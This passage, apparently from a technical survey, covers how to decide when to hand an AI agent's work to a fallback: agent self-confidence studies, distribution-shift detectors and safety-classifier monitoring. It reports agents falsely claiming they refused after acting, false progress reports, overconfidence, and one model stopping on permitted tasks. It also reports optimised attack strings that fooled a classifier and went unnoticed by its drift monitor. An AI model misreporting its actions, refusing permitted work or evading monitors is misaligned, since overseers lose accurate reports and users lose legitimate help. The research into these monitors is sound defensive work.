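| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The inflated predictions are easier to fix than the weak ranking of tasks by confidence. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated probabilities into observed success rates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it cut the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and success rate, from 0.42 to 0.01. But the curve keeps the tasks in the same order, so the AUROC stayed at about 0.58, with a confidence interval (0.46 to 0.70) that includes 0.5, the value expected by chance.

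A rough calculation suggests that the recalibrated predictions vary too little between tasks to be much use as a trigger. If the scores of successes and failures follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.58 and a success rate of 35% put nine in ten predictions between about 25% and 46%. An operator who wanted to leave the agent alone only when its predicted chance of success was at least 80% would never leave it alone.

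When 65% or more of tasks fail, a 7% demotion threshold sends every task to the fallback even without a confidence signal. Confidence would be useful for picking out the few tasks that don't need review, but these models were too often highly confident. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the predictions for failing tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, and the three models mostly made the same wrong forecasts.

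Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. When asked to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the agent gave a 45% chance of success before starting, because the solution depended on the exact name of an option in the browser engine and it had no reference to check. After seeing a neat patch, the reviewer put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed. Forecasts made before starting had a higher AUROC than the reviewer's estimates for all three models, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

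Telling the reviewer to hunt for bugs helped some models. The instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, which recalibration could have done at no cost. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell by 8 points on good patches and 16 on bad ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. That gain wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09), and a bug-hunting review cost more than twice as much as an ordinary one.

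Small models tend to overestimate themselves more. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points on two benchmarks. Two models with nine billion parameters overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. This is a problem for designs that pair a cheap model with an expensive fallback, because they use the cheap model's confidence to decide when to escalate.

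### Whether the warning comes in time

A reviewer's verdict on a finished patch can block the merge, but it can't prevent anything the agent did earlier in the run. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, measured how agents' confidence changes during a run. They gave five open-weight models three sets of hard research questions and allowed up to 80 tool calls per question for searching the web and reading pages. The agents stated their confidence at every step, and the researchers also computed four measures from the token probabilities.

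At the end of a run, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal exceeded 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

For a trigger that has to keep false alarms rare, the gap between 0.85 and 0.60 is larger than it looks. Assume again that the warning scores of successes and failures follow normal distributions with equal spread, with means d standard deviations apart. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

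AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

detection rate at 5% false alarms = Φ(d − 1.645)

At an AUROC of 0.85, d is 1.47 and the trigger catches about 43% of failures. At 0.60, d is 0.36 and it catches about 10%, so the halfway alarm has a likelihood ratio of only 2.

Real scores may not be normally distributed, but results at Li and colleagues' own thresholds support a similar conclusion. Halfway through a run, a trigger that fired whenever confidence was below 90% caught 96% of failures, but only because it fired on almost every run. Of the runs it flagged, 64% failed, compared with 62% of all runs. At the end of the run, the same threshold caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the runs it flagged failed.

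Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent gives up one line of search and tries another. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different combinations of clues. The fourth search led to the right man, and confidence rose to 85%. A trigger set to fire below 60% would have stopped the agent on the search that found the answer.

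On BrowseComp, one of the three question sets, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. Before the last switch, confidence had almost no correlation with whether the final answer was right (below 0.15). Five steps after it, the correlation was 0.3 to 0.5. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because steps after the last switch are also nearer the end of the run, where confidence is more informative anyway.

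Coding tasks provide a partial test, since commands that change files make it harder to abandon a path. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, agents switched less often, and the halfway AUROC for three models was between 0.66 and 0.78. The early signal was weaker in Kaddour and colleagues' coding experiment, where the halfway AUROC was 0.51 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.64 for Gemini 3 Pro. Confidence in that experiment mostly fell with time. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through its runs to 17% at three quarters, and the drop was almost the same in successful and failed runs, so a fixed threshold on that signal would act much like a time limit.

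How useful a late signal is depends on what the agent can do. A research agent that only reads pages hasn't affected anything by the time it finishes, so a trigger can still withhold its answer. Li and colleagues compared two published methods for such agents. One restarts the task if the final confidence is below 90%, and the other makes the agent pause and rethink whenever its confidence falls below 80% during the run. Restarting gave more accurate answers for a similar number of steps, with both models tested and on all three question sets. If an agent deletes files or sends messages as it works, the warning has to come earlier, so a good score on the last step is of little use. Researchers can locate even the halfway point only afterwards, because nobody watching a live run knows how long it will be.

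### Hard tasks and failing runs

Some researchers report much better early warnings, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, argue that many of these scores come from recognising hard tasks. In their example, an agent tries two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that never looks at the runs gives every run of the first task a 10% chance of failure and every run of the second 90%. Its AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.90. Within either task, its AUROC is exactly 0.50, because every run has the same score.

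An operator can use a score like that to decide whether to give the agent the task, but not to decide when to interrupt a run, because the score doesn't change during the run. Benchmarks obscure the difference between these two uses because they contain so many tasks. In the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the overall AUROC were between different tasks or different models.

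Early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 when the comparison included only attempts by the same model at the same task. These monitors included classifiers that read internal activations, as Ruan and colleagues' trigger does. Ruan and colleagues tested their trigger on tasks that weren't in its training data, but such a classifier can still learn to recognize hard tasks. The same doubt applies to the Terminal-Bench results. The signal was stronger later in a run and for weaker agents.

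Stopping runs early became worthwhile only when the same-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Under a normal approximation, a monitor in that range catches 41% to 67% of failures at a 5% false alarm rate, while one with an AUROC of 0.55 catches 7%. These break-even points are for saving tokens within a fixed budget, and a more harmful failure would justify acting on a weaker signal. At an AUROC of 0.50, though, using the monitor to choose which runs to demote is no better than choosing at random.

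Training can make early confidence more informative. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) describes training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to state, at each step, the chance that the whole task would succeed. The reward for a stated confidence c is 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The expected reward is highest when c equals the true probability of success, so the model gains nothing by misstating it unless another part of training rewards a different number. Hathidara first trained the model on recorded runs from two text-based games and a simulated shop, then compared the result with a baseline that used only the step number and the length of the output.

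| Environment | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained | AUROC, step number and output length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The baseline did better than the trained confidence in the two games because failing runs last longer. When Hathidara let the untrained agent play ALFWorld live, about 20% of its runs succeeded, but those runs contained only about 6% of all steps, so a failing run was roughly four times as long as a successful one. Any late step therefore probably belongs to a failure. The step number can't help an early trigger, though, because every run has a first step. In experiments with four other models for their survey, Lin and colleagues also found that stated confidence didn't consistently beat the step number. Still, training had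 improved the confidence signal. After Hathidara removed the part that step number and length could explain, the AUROC was 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81 in the three environments, compared with about 0.5 before training.

Hathidara then trained the agent while it played ALFWorld live, with several attempts at each task, which made it possible to separate hard tasks from failing attempts. At the first step, the overall AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, depending on the reward, but the AUROC among attempts at the same task stayed around chance. The agent had learned to tell sooner which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. In TextWorld, the same-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but did not rise over the full run.

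That is enough for a trigger that acts at the start. In ALFWorld, about 20% of all runs succeeded before training, and 49% of the most confident tenth of early steps came from successful runs. After training, that share rose to between 56% and 66%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The calibration error also fell, from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but Hathidara attributes much of that to the agent learning to state low numbers in an environment where it usually fails.

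### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated run

A designer can't reliably avoid having the system predict a distant outcome by asking for its confidence at each step and multiplying the answers. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin. Suppose a task has two steps that must both succeed, and both succeed if a single flip of a fair coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. A stated confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for each step, and the product is 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, 50% is still perfectly calibrated for each step and the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds.

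The error grows with the length of the task. An agent might take ten steps, each with a calibrated confidence of 95%. If the steps fail independently, the whole task succeeds 60% of the time. If every failure comes from one misreading of the instructions that spoils all ten steps at once, it succeeds 95% of the time. If no two steps ever fail in the same run, it succeeds 50% of the time. The step-by-step confidences are identical in all three cases, so no formula that uses only those numbers can give the task's chance of success. Agents also repair some of their mistakes, so a failed step doesn't always mean a failed task.

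The alternative is to calibrate directly against the final outcome, separately at each stage of the run. Lin and colleagues recommend this because errors at different stages can cancel out when averaged. In their experiments, which allowed up to 50 steps, averaging over all stages hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run. A trigger with a single threshold for the whole run would fire too rarely in those late stages, when the agent has done the most.

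### The newest models

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, as agents in a simulated home. Each model attempted the same 100 tasks, from waving a hand to chores with several parts. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or knocked an object out of the agent's hand without an error message. Before and during each task, the model predicted which requirements it would meet and gave its confidence in that prediction.

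Most of the models were still badly overconfident. Their calibration error before starting a task ranged from 14 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Terra to 55 for a DeepSeek model, and recalibration on other tasks brought all eight below 14. The results differed more clearly from earlier ones in discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87 before the task and 0.72 to 0.81 during it. Kaddour and colleagues had found 0.53 to 0.64 before and 0.49 to 0.64 during.

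Newer models may be better at this, but the two experiments also differ in ways that would raise Yang and colleagues' scores. Yang and colleagues measured whether confidence separates correct predictions from incorrect ones, so a model that confidently and correctly predicts its own failure scores well. A trigger for these models would have to use the prediction as well as the confidence. Their tasks also vary much more in difficulty than a set of software changes, and each model tried each task only once, so the results can't show whether a model can tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Yang and colleagues also report AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.87 for predictions made within a single run, where differences in task difficulty can't affect the result. But a single run has only one outcome, so these AUROCs measure whether a model is less confident in the predictions it gets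 wrong, not whether it is less confident in runs that fail.

The experiment also shows that a confidence trigger is likely to miss failures the agent hasn't noticed, because the agent has no reason to become less confident. In one run, a piece of bread fell to the floor before the agent could eat it. The model took its empty hand as a sign that it had eaten the bread and reported progress with 88% confidence, although the bread was in plain view. Across all eight models, confidence in the final outcome rose after false reports of progress, though by less than after true ones. A direct check of the world, such as whether the bread is still there, would catch some of these failures.

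### Whether agents stop themselves

Some designs have no explicit threshold and rely on the agent to refuse or ask when it shouldn't continue. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 models do this, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In each pair, one version was fine to carry out, and the other had a single change that made acting wrong, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two contradictory records. A model got credit for a pair only if it acted on the first version and held back on the second, so always acting and always refusing both scored zero.

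The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models acted correctly on 81% of the tasks they should have done and held back on 59% of those they shouldn't have. Being better at the tasks didn't make models better at holding back, and a model that completed one version of a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the other. The models were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to report information.

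Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but held back more often. It stopped on 79% of the tasks where it should have stopped, compared with 65% for Gemini, but went ahead on only 76.5% of the tasks where it should have gone ahead, compared with 90.5%. The benchmark weights the two kinds of task equally, but most requests in ordinary use are fine, so Claude's caution would cause far more unnecessary stops than the nearly equal scores suggest.

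Some agents stopped too late. When a user asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, agents carried out the action and then told the user they had refused. For GPT-5.1, the share was about 10% on tasks that changed something. An operator who counted refusals from the agents' messages would record these runs as successful demotions, so refusals should be counted from the action log.

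Where the problem came to light only during the task, 74% of the agents that failed to hold back had already received evidence of it in a tool's output. A separate check on that output, made before any action that changes something, wouldn't have depended on the agent's doubts about itself.

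## Using distribution-shift detectors as the trigger

A distribution-shift detector compares the inputs that reach the system with a reference set, which is a sample of inputs from a period when the system worked acceptably. It doesn't rely on the system's own estimate of how likely it is to succeed. A one-input detector scores each input separately, so it can trigger a demotion for a single action. A stream detector pools evidence from many inputs to test whether the overall pattern has changed, which suits demotions that last for a session or longer.

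### Scoring a single input

Either kind of detector needs a score that tends to be higher for unusual inputs. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) mentions several candidates, including a classifier's confidence, the likelihood of the input under a model of the training data, and the confidence that a language model states in words. The paper's image tests use entropy, which is higher when a classifier spreads its probability more evenly over the possible labels. With three labels, probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give an entropy of 0.11, while 40%, 30% and 30% give 1.09. Overconfidence is again a problem for scores based on confidence, because a strange input that the system confidently misreads gets an ordinary score.

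An entropy of 1.09 doesn't tell a designer whether to act. The conformal p-value, which Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *WATCH*, replaces the raw score with a rank. For a coding agent with a reference set of 999 ordinary commands, it works like this:

1. Score all 999 reference commands, then score the new command in the same way.
2. Count how many of the 1,000 scores are at least as high as the new command's, including its own.
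3. Divide by 1,000 to get the p-value.
4. Send the command to the fallback if the p-value is at or below a chosen level, such as 1%.

If four reference commands score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and the trigger fires. When the new command comes from the same source as the reference set, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the false alarm rate is at most 1%. Even a useless score would keep false alarms to 1%, but it would also catch only about 1% of failures.

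The guarantee covers one command at a time. For a session of 200 commands, the earlier calculation for Claude Code implies a level of about 0.005%, not 1%. The lowest p-value this procedure can give is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of reference commands, so the designer would need at least 19,999 of them before the trigger could fire.

### Betting that a stream has changed

A conformal test martingale combines the ranks of successive inputs into one running total. *Retrain or not retrain* argued for using such martingales to detect when a prediction algorithm needs retraining. The total is the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. For each new input:

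1. Find r, the share of reference scores below the new score. A value near 1 means that the input looks odd.
2. Multiply the gambler's wealth by 1 + η(r − 0.5), where η is a stake that the gambler chose before seeing r, using only earlier inputs.
3. Raise an alarm if the wealth has reached 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm.

With a stake of 0.5, an input that outranks 90% of the reference set multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and one that outranks only 10% multiplies it by 0.8. If nothing has changed, r averages 0.5, so the average multiplier is 1 whatever the stake, and no betting strategy makes money on average.

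This fairness limits false alarms over the whole life of the monitor. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/α. Because the bets are fair, the average wealth across many unchanged streams can't exceed 1. Wealth is never negative, so if a share f of those streams reached 1/α, they would contribute at least f/α to the average. Therefore f/α is at most 1, and f is at most α. This is Ville's inequality.

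With α at 1%, the alarm comes when wealth reaches 100. If wealth is 1 when a shift occurs and then grows by 20% with each observation, the alarm comes at the 26th observation. Lowering α to 0.1% delays it only to the 38th. CUSUM, by contrast, controls the average time between false alarms, so it will eventually raise one.

The estimate of 26 observations is optimistic, since a stake of 0.5 earns 20% every time only if every input outranks 90% of the reference set. The stake can't exceed 2 without risking negative wealth, so one input can at most double the wealth, and reaching 100 takes at least seven inputs, however unusual they are. A stream detector using this betting rule therefore can't stop a single unusual command that would delete a database.

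### Contaminated reference sets and late shifts

In the standard method, each input joins the reference set after the detector has ranked it. This makes the ranks independent when the distribution hasn't changed, which the guarantee requires. After a shift, however, the new inputs fill the reference set and begin to look normal. Suppose the set starts with 1,000 normal inputs and every later input scores higher than all 1,000. The first new input outranks the whole set. After 1,000 arrivals, a typical new input outranks 75% of the growing set, and after 9,000 it outranks only 55%. If the detector hasn't raised an alarm by then, further evidence accumulates very slowly.

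Freezing the reference set prevents this contamination but can cause false alarms. If the frozen sample happens to score slightly low, ordinary inputs will look slightly high for as long as the monitor runs, and the gambler will keep winning from that accident. Shaer and colleagues therefore tax each bet by the largest error the frozen sample is likely to contain. For n reference inputs, and a probability δ that the true error is larger, their tests on simulated data use

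ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

With n = 500 reference inputs and δ = 10%, ε is about 0.055, so wealth grows steadily only if the average rank rises above 55.5% or falls below 44.5%. With 100 reference inputs, the average would have to move 12 percentage points from 50%. In tests on corrupted photographs, the taxed method detected shifts faster than the standard one once it had about 500 reference inputs.

The tax weakens the guarantee. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α only if the reference sample is a good one, and there is a chance of up to δ that it isn't. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) gives the overall limit as α + (1 − α)δ. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, which Shaer and colleagues used on simulated data, the limit is 14.5%.

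*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) replaces the tax with an exact correction. A frozen set of 99 values divides the scale into 100 gaps, and the first new input is equally likely to fall into any of them. The gap it falls into is probably wide, so the chance that the second input lands in the same gap rises from 1% to 2/101, or about 2%. Kuang and Xia recalculate these probabilities after every input and have the gambler bet against them. The correction keeps the overall false alarm probability at or below α, and it reached 80% detection sooner than the taxed method in all of Shaer and colleagues' simulated settings.

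The monitor still needs a large reference set. When a shift is present from the start, the expected signal per input falls to about half once the monitor has seen as many new inputs as reference inputs, because the corrected probabilities also adapt to the new data. Kuang and Xia prove that a fixed reference set limits the power of any detector that keeps its guarantee for every possible distribution of scores.

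Late shifts cause a different delay, because a gambler who bets before anything has changed slowly loses money. At a constant stake of 0.5, the gambler in the worked example would lose so much wealth over 4,000 normal inputs that the alarm would need about 260 unusual inputs instead of 26. Shaer and colleagues reduce the loss by setting small stakes to zero, but Liu and colleagues found that the median delay of the taxed method still grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal inputs.

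Their solution divides the initial wealth among many gamblers, each of whom holds cash until a different starting time. The gambler who starts just after the shift has lost nothing but has only a small share of the wealth. The extra evidence needed grows with the logarithm of the time before the shift. In the worked example, a shift after 4,000 normal inputs requires about 45 more inputs, plus a smaller term. Liu and colleagues prove that no detector with a lifetime limit on false alarms can avoid this logarithmic growth. In their experiments, when shifts came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal inputs, the method detected them two to five times faster than earlier methods.

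### Why a shift isn't a failure

All these improvements make a detector better at determining whether the inputs have changed, but a demotion should depend on whether the system is now more likely to fail. In the pole-balancing experiment described earlier, Lin and colleagues measured both the familiarity and the safety of the motion. Familiarity was the likelihood of the motion under a model of the training runs. Safety was a margin based on how close the pole came to tilting 12 degrees and the cart to moving 2.4 units from the centre over 20 steps.

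The controller stayed safe under many unfamiliar conditions, but it performed worse with stronger gravity and with some pole lengths. A trigger based on likelihood would have fired in those cases too, but it couldn't have distinguished them from the harmless ones.

For simulated cars, Lin and colleagues instead predict the future path, calculate its safety margin and allow for prediction error. The allowance grows after each error it failed to cover and shrinks after each one it covered. Over a long period, the share of uncovered errors settles near a chosen target, even if the inputs keep changing. The method can correct itself because the car's actual path soon shows how accurate each prediction was. However, the target applies only to the long-run average, so the allowance can still be too small too often just after a sudden change.

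Prinster and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from a patient's age. If more young adults arrive, the inputs shift but predictions may improve, because the training data contain many young adults and their risk is low and easy to predict. If the hospital starts admitting patients much older than those in the training data, the shift may be harmful. If a new microbe makes children severely ill, patients' ages may not change, but the model's predictions for children will be wrong.

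### Testing whether errors have increased

The direct way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones is to test the error rate, which requires the correct answers (labels) for past cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compare a model's average error since deployment with its error during testing. They calculate a statistical lower limit on the error since deployment and an upper limit on the testing error, and raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a set tolerance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also monitors the average error since deployment, and treats an alarm as a possible reason to stop deployment and retrain the model.

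A running average responds slowly to a late change. If a system fails on 5% of its first 1,000 cases and 20% of later ones, the average takes about 154 more cases to pass 7%, even without statistical uncertainty.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the current risk instead. In this test, a gambler bets against the claim that the expected loss is at or below a limit ε. Each case multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(z − ε), where λ is the stake and z is the loss on that case, from 0 for a success to 1 for a complete failure. The method makes no assumption about the kind of shift, but someone has to supply the correct answer after every decision.

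With a 7% limit and a stake of 2, each failure multiplies the gambler's wealth by 2.86 and each success multiplies it by 0.86. If the failure rate is exactly 7%, the average multiplier is 1. If the failure rate has risen to 20%, wealth growing at the average rate takes about 51 cases to go from 1 to 100, and about ten of those cases are failures. A stake of 2 is almost the best for those rates, so changing it wouldn't help much. This test can show that a system has become less reliable at a task where each mistake is minor, but it can't provide a warning before the first failure.

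*WATCH* combines a test of the inputs with a test of the errors. When the input test suggests a shift, the method gives more weight to the reference cases that resemble the new inputs. If young adults have become three times as common, for example, reference errors on young adults count for more in determining whether the latest errors are unusual. The method raises an alarm if the errors still look unusual after this reweighting, or if the new patients are too different from any in the reference set, but not if the new mix of patients fully explains an increase in errors. An alarm without a detected change in the inputs suggests that the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed, as with the new microbe. The error test needs labels, so it can't register a failed prediction until the patient's outcome is known.

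When labels arrive too late, a designer can replace them with predictions of error. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model on labelled data to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. They then use further labelled data to choose a cutoff that separates high-error from low-error cases. In use, the monitor tracks the share of inputs whose predicted error is above the cutoff and raises an alarm when that share has clearly increased.

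The method can work even when the error predictor is quite poor. Amoukou and colleagues tested it on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health data, after removing most examples of certain groups from the first model's training data. The predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in error. Yet once those groups returned, the cutoff picked out between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases, and usually fewer than a quarter of the cases it picked out had low errors.

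The false alarm guarantee then assumes that cases with a high predicted error but a low actual one don't become more common, which nobody can check without labels. This assumption would fail if the traffic shifted towards inputs that look hard but aren't. The predictor also uses only the inputs, so it can't detect a new microbe that leaves them unchanged. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that label-free methods that look for a shift are prone to false alarms when the shift is harmless, and tracks disagreement between models instead.

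| Method | What an alarm means | What it needs during use |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal p-value | This input is unusual | The input only |
| Conformal test martingale on input scores | The stream of inputs has changed | The inputs only |
| Lin and colleagues | The system may soon break a stated safety rule | The system's state, including what happened after each prediction |
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | The average error since deployment is too high | Correct answers |
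| Timans and colleagues | The expected loss has exceeded a limit | The correct answer after each decision |
| *WATCH* | Errors are unusual even after allowing for mild input shifts | Correct answers |
| Amoukou and colleagues | More inputs have a high predicted error | The inputs only, plus an assumption about the error predictor |

Detectors that need only an AI agent's inputs are the easiest to run before it acts, but they provide the least direct evidence of failure. Coding agents sometimes get labels quickly, for example from automated tests, but it may take days to learn whether a change was what the user wanted.

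### A test on safety classifiers

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) applied stream detection to four classifiers that score prompts for harmful content: two small ones based on the DeBERTa language model, and the larger Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Leong tested each on five types of shift: paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish (a Singaporean form of English), harmful passages inside long texts, real jailbreak prompts, and harmful prompts with a character string that an algorithm had optimised to fool a classifier. With 20 random repetitions and two window sizes, there were 800 runs.

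Each run presented 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from the shifted set. The monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. The statistic is the largest gap between the shares of the two samples that fall below the same score. For example, if 95% of the early scores but only 65% of the recent ones are below 0.5, the statistic is at least 0.30. Leong set the alarm threshold using 50 streams with no shift.

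In 86.8% of runs, the monitor raised its first alarm after the shift began and stayed silent on a paired stream without a shift. In the other runs, it raised a false alarm before the shift, on the paired stream, or both. Insensitivity wasn't the problem, since the monitor eventually fired on all 800 shifted streams. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Averaged over both window sizes, the delay ranged from about 24 prompts for one of the DeBERTa classifiers on real jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard on Singlish. An operator who tuned the monitor on one classifier could therefore badly misjudge the delay on another.

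These delays assume that every prompt after the change comes from the shifted set. In a simulation that mixed shifted and unshifted prompts, the same statistic needed at least 20% of them to be shifted to detect the change in four out of five streams, and detection took about 365 prompts. CUSUM could detect a shifted share of 4%, but only after about 930 prompts.

Ordinary variety in the traffic caused many false alarms. Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, including general conversation, code and creative writing, and scored them with one of the DeBERTa classifiers. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%. On the same kind of mixture, CUSUM had a false alarm rate of 100% in one run and 6.6% in another.

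The increase in the false alarm rate is large enough to change a decision about demotion. That classifier's monitor fired after the onset in 87% of shifted runs, so a false alarm rate of 4.3% would give a likelihood ratio of about 20, and a rate of 23.4% would give a ratio of less than 4. In the earlier worked example, where 1% of cases fail, an alarm justifies a demotion only if the ratio is at least 7.5. This comparison favors the monitor because it counts every shift as a failure.

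Leong constructed the shifts, most of which replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones. A classifier that correctly gives the harmful prompts high scores will trigger the alarm. The 86.8% therefore measures how often the monitor detected a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The runs with long texts show this unintentionally. The test software cut each text to its first 1,000 characters, which left only harmless material in two-thirds of them, but the monitor still met the detection standard in 143 of the 160 runs.

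Leong also tried a conformal test martingale, which kept false alarms at or below 1% on unshifted streams for all four classifiers without a separate threshold for each. The martingale was much less sensitive for the larger models. When simulated shifted prompts gradually rose to 20% of the traffic, it detected the change in 13% of Llama Guard streams, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor detected it in 97%. The martingale also reused a frozen reference set without a proven correction, so the low false alarm rate measured on those streams is not guaranteed.

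For long deployments, Leong recommends updating the reference set as ordinary traffic changes. That would prevent many alarms about harmless drift, but it would also let a slow, harmful change become part of the monitor's baseline. Leong advises operators to have drift alarms reviewed rather than let them restrict a system automatically. This makes sense because the false alarm rate depends so much on the mix of traffic.

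### Failures on normal-looking inputs

The most basic failure a shift detector misses is a mistake on a familiar input. GPT-5.2-Codex failed 65% of the software tasks that Kaddour and colleagues gave it. If a designer built the reference set from those tasks and then gave the agent more of the same kind, the inputs would look normal and the agent would keep failing at about the same rate. The detector doesn't measure whether the system was good enough to begin with. It is also unlikely to fire when an agent that usually follows a routine instruction misreads it once.

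A distribution-shift detector can also miss a change in the correct answer. If a company shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30, customers may send the same requests as before, but an agent that follows the old policy will approve refunds it should now refuse. Only a check on outcomes, or on the policy itself, would reveal the error.

Shift detectors also miss some changes in the inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed that a standard conformal test martingale can't detect a harmful shift that was already present when monitoring began, because every input then comes from the same shifted source. When a shift that reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points came early in deployment, only a small fraction of 50 simulated monitors detected it. A reference set from the original tests would help detect shifts that were present from the start, provided that those tests resembled the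 intended use.

The gambler can also miss a shift because of how they bet. Kuang and Xia give the example of scores that spread out equally in both directions. Very high and very low ranks become more common, but the average rank stays at 50%, so a gambler who bets on the average has nothing to win. A second gambler who bets on how far the ranks are from the middle can detect this change, but the designer has to think of that bet in advance. Splitting the initial wealth between the two gamblers preserves the false alarm guarantee.

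An attack can cause a failure and also make the input look safer. Leong took 22 harmful prompts whose added characters had fooled one of the DeBERTa classifiers and used them to test the monitor on that classifier's scores. The monitor missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs because the prompts scored close to harmless ones. The small number of prompts probably contributed, since the monitor on Llama Guard fired in only 14 of 40 runs even though Llama Guard gave most of the same prompts high scores. But more prompts of this kind wouldn't necessarily make the fooled classifier's scores look suspicious, while comparing them with a second classifier's scores can show that the two disagree.

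## Using disagreement between monitors as the trigger

If one monitor labels a command safe and another labels it dangerous, at least one is wrong. Comparing the labels doesn't require the correct answer or a reference set, so it can be done before the command runs.

Engineers used such comparisons long before language models existed. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two cases. On the Airbus A310, two programs on separate processors control the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a fixed delay, and backup procedures let the crew fly on and land. On railways around Gothenburg, the signals turn red if the outputs of two programs differ. Neither system has to identify which program is wrong, because the fallback is safe either way.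 Redundant sensors allow the same comparison, though the fallback may be less safe. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot handed control to the pilots after ice made the airspeed readings inconsistent.

Two monitors that disagree contradict each other only if they check for the same thing with similar strictness. For example, the first stage of Claude Code's classifier errs towards blocking, so it will disagree with the second stage even when nothing unusual is happening.

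### What two monitors miss together

An operator learns less when two monitors agree than when they disagree. If both approve a command, they may both be right or they may share a mistake, and comparing their outputs cannot distinguish the two cases.

Suppose that each monitor misses 10% of dangerous commands. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% × 10% = 1%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula, in which p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses:

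both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

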